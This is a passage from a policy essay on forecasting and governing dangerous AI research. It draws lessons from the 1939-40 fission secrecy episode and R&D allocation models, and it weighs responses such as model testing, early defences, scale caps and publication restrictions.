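| June 1940 | A committee begins screening American papers on fission |

Szilard first wrote to Joliot nine weeks before Joliot refused, but the formal proposal came only a week before the refusal, about two weeks after the French had published their first result. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing in February that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter was much more tentative and said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

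Physicists in America also disagreed with one another. When Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. In March he reluctantly agreed to delay publication, but the French paper was already out.

The French also feared Hitler but had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also expected others to publish first, which could cost it funding to develop nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Niels Bohr. They also doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany.

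Some of these beliefs were mistaken. The French thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but only one other, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. British physicists had promised their support, and a group in Washington had agreed to withhold future results. Joliot's team also complained that American newspapers already had the story, but the report they meant described a harmless side effect. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US history, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart's version is probably more reliable, since he quotes the cables.

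The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union. It's less clear how much longer those programmes would have taken without it, because physicists at Columbia had reached similar results independently.

### Why secrecy worked a year later

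To build a reactor, physicists needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing them. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this secret, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked Fermi to withhold the measurement.

Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But secrecy achieved so much partly because the Germans were mistaken about carbon. With an accurate measurement of their own, they would have learned the same thing without Fermi's.

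Wider agreement followed in June, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. Authors whose papers he held back would eventually get credit, with the original dates. The physicists had considered similar safeguards in 1939, but wider agreement came only once German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

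The committee also had a convenient place to screen papers, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through *Physical Review*. AI researchers, by contrast, can post a paper or code online without asking an editor. Even in 1940, the screening began too late for one important result. Two Berkeley researchers published the first step towards making plutonium in the journal's 15 June issue because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission.

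### Where a planner would put research money

Unlike the fission physicists, who worried about one result, a research agency has to divide its budget among whole fields. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) works out how it should do so when fields build on one another.

In their model, as in that of Pichler and colleagues, scientists produce more when the fields they draw on have larger stocks of knowledge. A planner divides a fixed number of scientists among the fields to make consumers as well off as possible over time. One can write the best division as:

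field j's research share = [r × (weight consumers put on j's products) + (sum, over every field i, of i's research share × i's reliance on j)] ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is how heavily the planner discounts the future, divided by how quickly new research adds to knowledge. The planner gives a field a larger share if it makes things people want or helps other fields that should get large shares. When r is high, the shares depend mostly on what consumers want now. As r approaches zero, each field's share approaches its "innovation centrality", which measures how much its research contributes to long-run growth through the whole network.

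Take a made-up economy with two fields, chips and consumer goods. Consumers put a weight of 10% on chips and 90% on goods. Goods research relies equally on both fields, while chip research relies 90% on chips and 10% on goods. The best allocation is then:

| r | Chips | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| Close to zero | 83% | 17% |

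The same shares measure how much slowing a field reduces welfare. When r is 0.1, permanently halving chip research reduces welfare about 2.7 times as much as halving goods research, although consumers care nine times as much about the goods. Slowing a central field reduces welfare more because that field helps many others, which is also why it deserves more money.

Liu and Ma estimated the real network from over 36 million patents filed worldwide between 1976 and 2020, divided into 131 technology classes. They used tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others to separate the effect of upstream research from shocks that hit related fields together. Patenting in a field responded to earlier innovation in the fields upstream of it, but not in those downstream. This is better causal evidence than the earlier patent forecasts provided, but it applies to broad classes and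 can't identify a single necessary method.

Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central classes. In their June 2024 draft, Liu and Ma estimate that moving from the actual US allocation in 2010 to the best one would be worth about as much as a permanent 8% rise in consumption. In their 2021 abstract, they reported a gain of more than 19.6% just from matching Japan's efficiency, so the estimate appears to depend a lot on how they set up the calculation.

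The model has no term for harm, so it can help a funder estimate what would be lost by slowing computing research, but the funder would have to estimate the danger separately. The loss depends on the country. About 70% of the citations in US patents go to other US patents, while the domestic share is well under half for China, South Korea and Germany. A country that relies mostly on foreign knowledge loses less by slowing its own central fields, but it also reduces the danger less, because the foreign research continues.

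### Two illustrations

The first calculation uses the invented tool with 14% precision, which made 49.5 false flags for every 8 correct ones. Suppose a funder slows every flagged area. Let H be the harm avoided per correct flag, after subtracting any benefits lost there, and let C be the benefits lost per false flag. Slowing pays only if:

8 × H > 49.5 × C, which means H > 6.2 × C

At 50% precision, H would only have to exceed C, while at 2% it would have to be 49 times as large. H counts only the harm that slowing research prevents, so if competitors carry on and the delay works one time in four, the total harm at stake has to be about 25 times C.

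A catastrophe could easily be that much worse than a delay in useful research, so slowing research may sometimes be justified. But a large enough H would justify slowing almost any area, and an official could reach either answer by changing their guess for H. Neither H nor the chance that a delay works comes from the citation network.

The second calculation uses the growth model with two linked technologies, also with invented numbers. If a government tries to slow the downstream technology by stopping the growth of research effort on the upstream one, downstream growth falls from 4.25% to 3.75% a year, so progress that would have taken ten years takes about 11.3. The upstream technology's growth falls from 2.75% to 1.25%, a drop of three times as many percentage points.

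The modeled slowdown freezes the growth of research effort rather than banning the research, and the model can't represent an advance that enables a later capability. If a downstream capability strictly needed one upstream result, blocking that result could delay the capability much longer. In a broad field with many routes forward, though, a modest slowdown causes little delay.

### Responses that tolerate false alarms

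| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What it needs to work | Tolerates many false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for the capability | Staff time and computing power | Access to models and a good test | Yes |
| Funding defences early | Often small, if the defence has other uses | Time to build and install them | Usually |
| Delaying the work | Lost benefits, possibly in many other fields | Cooperation from competitors | No |
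| Restricting publication | Slower research and less outside criticism | Few groups and a point of control | No |

Testing is the best response to an imprecise warning. If a tool flags 58 areas, a testing team can examine models that use methods from those areas and drop the areas that look harmless. But testing finished models gives late notice, because it can detect a capability only once some model has it. Testing promising methods at several small sizes could give earlier notice, but only of capabilities that small models show some sign of.

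Defences take longer but can start before anyone is sure of the threat. Sandberg's examples are better screening of online DNA orders, faster vaccine development and encryption that resists quantum computers. Better vaccines would be valuable even if no attack ever came. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences alone, because they would have to work well enough against every weapon of mass destruction. Buying defences isn't enough, either. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange wants funders to plan in advance how they will help defenders work faster, including the people who install the fixes for cyberattacks.

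Sandbrink (2023), in *Panoptic dual-use management*, suggests a milder form of delay, in which funders of virus research use the risk of misuse as a tiebreaker between projects that are on the brink of getting funded. Researchers would then have a reason to propose safer projects. A false alarm does little harm because the funder already considered the two projects about equally good. The effect is correspondingly small, and in AI the tiebreaker wouldn't affect research that companies fund themselves.

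*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. Society learns about the dangers by using the technology more and by waiting, but scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap that changes with new information gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. A regulator could raise the cap after reassuring tests, so a false alarm would cause only a temporary delay. Waiting also leaves time to develop protections.

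The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and that the company has no competitors outside the regulator's control. Such a cap seems most promising for methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. It would be less effective against a method that makes small models dangerous.

Restricting publication is a poor response to warnings that are often false, because the damage can last. Since 1952, the US government has had formal powers to keep patents secret on security grounds. Sandberg cites evidence that secrecy orders reduced later invention and commercial use even after officials lifted them. Secrecy also removes papers and patents from the networks that forecasters rely on, so each restriction would make the next warning harder to produce.

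### Would publishing the list help an attacker?

Readers could also use a list of enabling advances to decide what to try. A list drawn entirely from public papers would contain no secret methods, but it would save them a search. A leading AI company would gain little, since its specialists already follow the field. A group with money and computing power but less expertise, such as a state programme entering the field late, would probably gain the most.

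False alarms would protect the public to some extent, because an attacker who used the 14% tool would also waste effort on about six areas for every useful one. But the attacker might need only one correct entry, while a defender would want to prepare for them all. The list would be more dangerous if it came with evidence that a method worked, which is roughly what the French paper supplied in April 1939, or if it showed which step was still missing.

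Ordinary competitors might respond to a warning more strongly than attackers would. Investors and companies could read "likely to enable much stronger AI" as a recommendation, which would speed up the research described in the warning.

Complete secrecy would cause problems too, because outsiders couldn't check how often the forecasts were wrong, and people who maintain vulnerable software wouldn't know what to prepare for. Agencies could publish the method without releasing all its current results. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, by Del Castello and Willis at the US research organisation RAND, openly describes a method for identifying which maturing life-science technologies might raise the most concern. A forecaster of AI research could likewise publish its method, past accuracy and broad areas of concern,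 but share specific missing steps only with people who can test or defend against them. It could release old lists once they were no longer sensitive, so that others could check their accuracy.

### Three-year forecasts at the pace of 2026

A warning is useful only if:

lead time > time to decide + time for the response to work

AI progress in 2026 leaves little time to act on a warning. The Map of Science usually forecasts three years ahead. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, it will grow about 200-fold in three years. A capability could go from harmless to dangerous well within that period, and developers could also replace the method named in the forecast.

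Long-range forecasts are still useful for slow preparations. Building vaccine factories and writing rules for companies that sell DNA can take years, and a broad forecast that AI will become much better at biology is enough for a government to start on them. It doesn't need to know which training method will make AI more useful to an attacker. A funder choosing between two training methods needs more recent evidence, such as experiments at several model sizes or conversations with specialists, and would have to gather it again every few months.

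It is easier to decide faster than to build a defence faster. A funder can agree in advance which test result would trigger more testing, money for defences or a limit on scale. Szilard had about five years of warning before fission was discovered, but he had no such agreement in place when it was. He and his friends spent more than a year arguing for censorship, which Breit's committee then took only a few weeks to impose in 1940.
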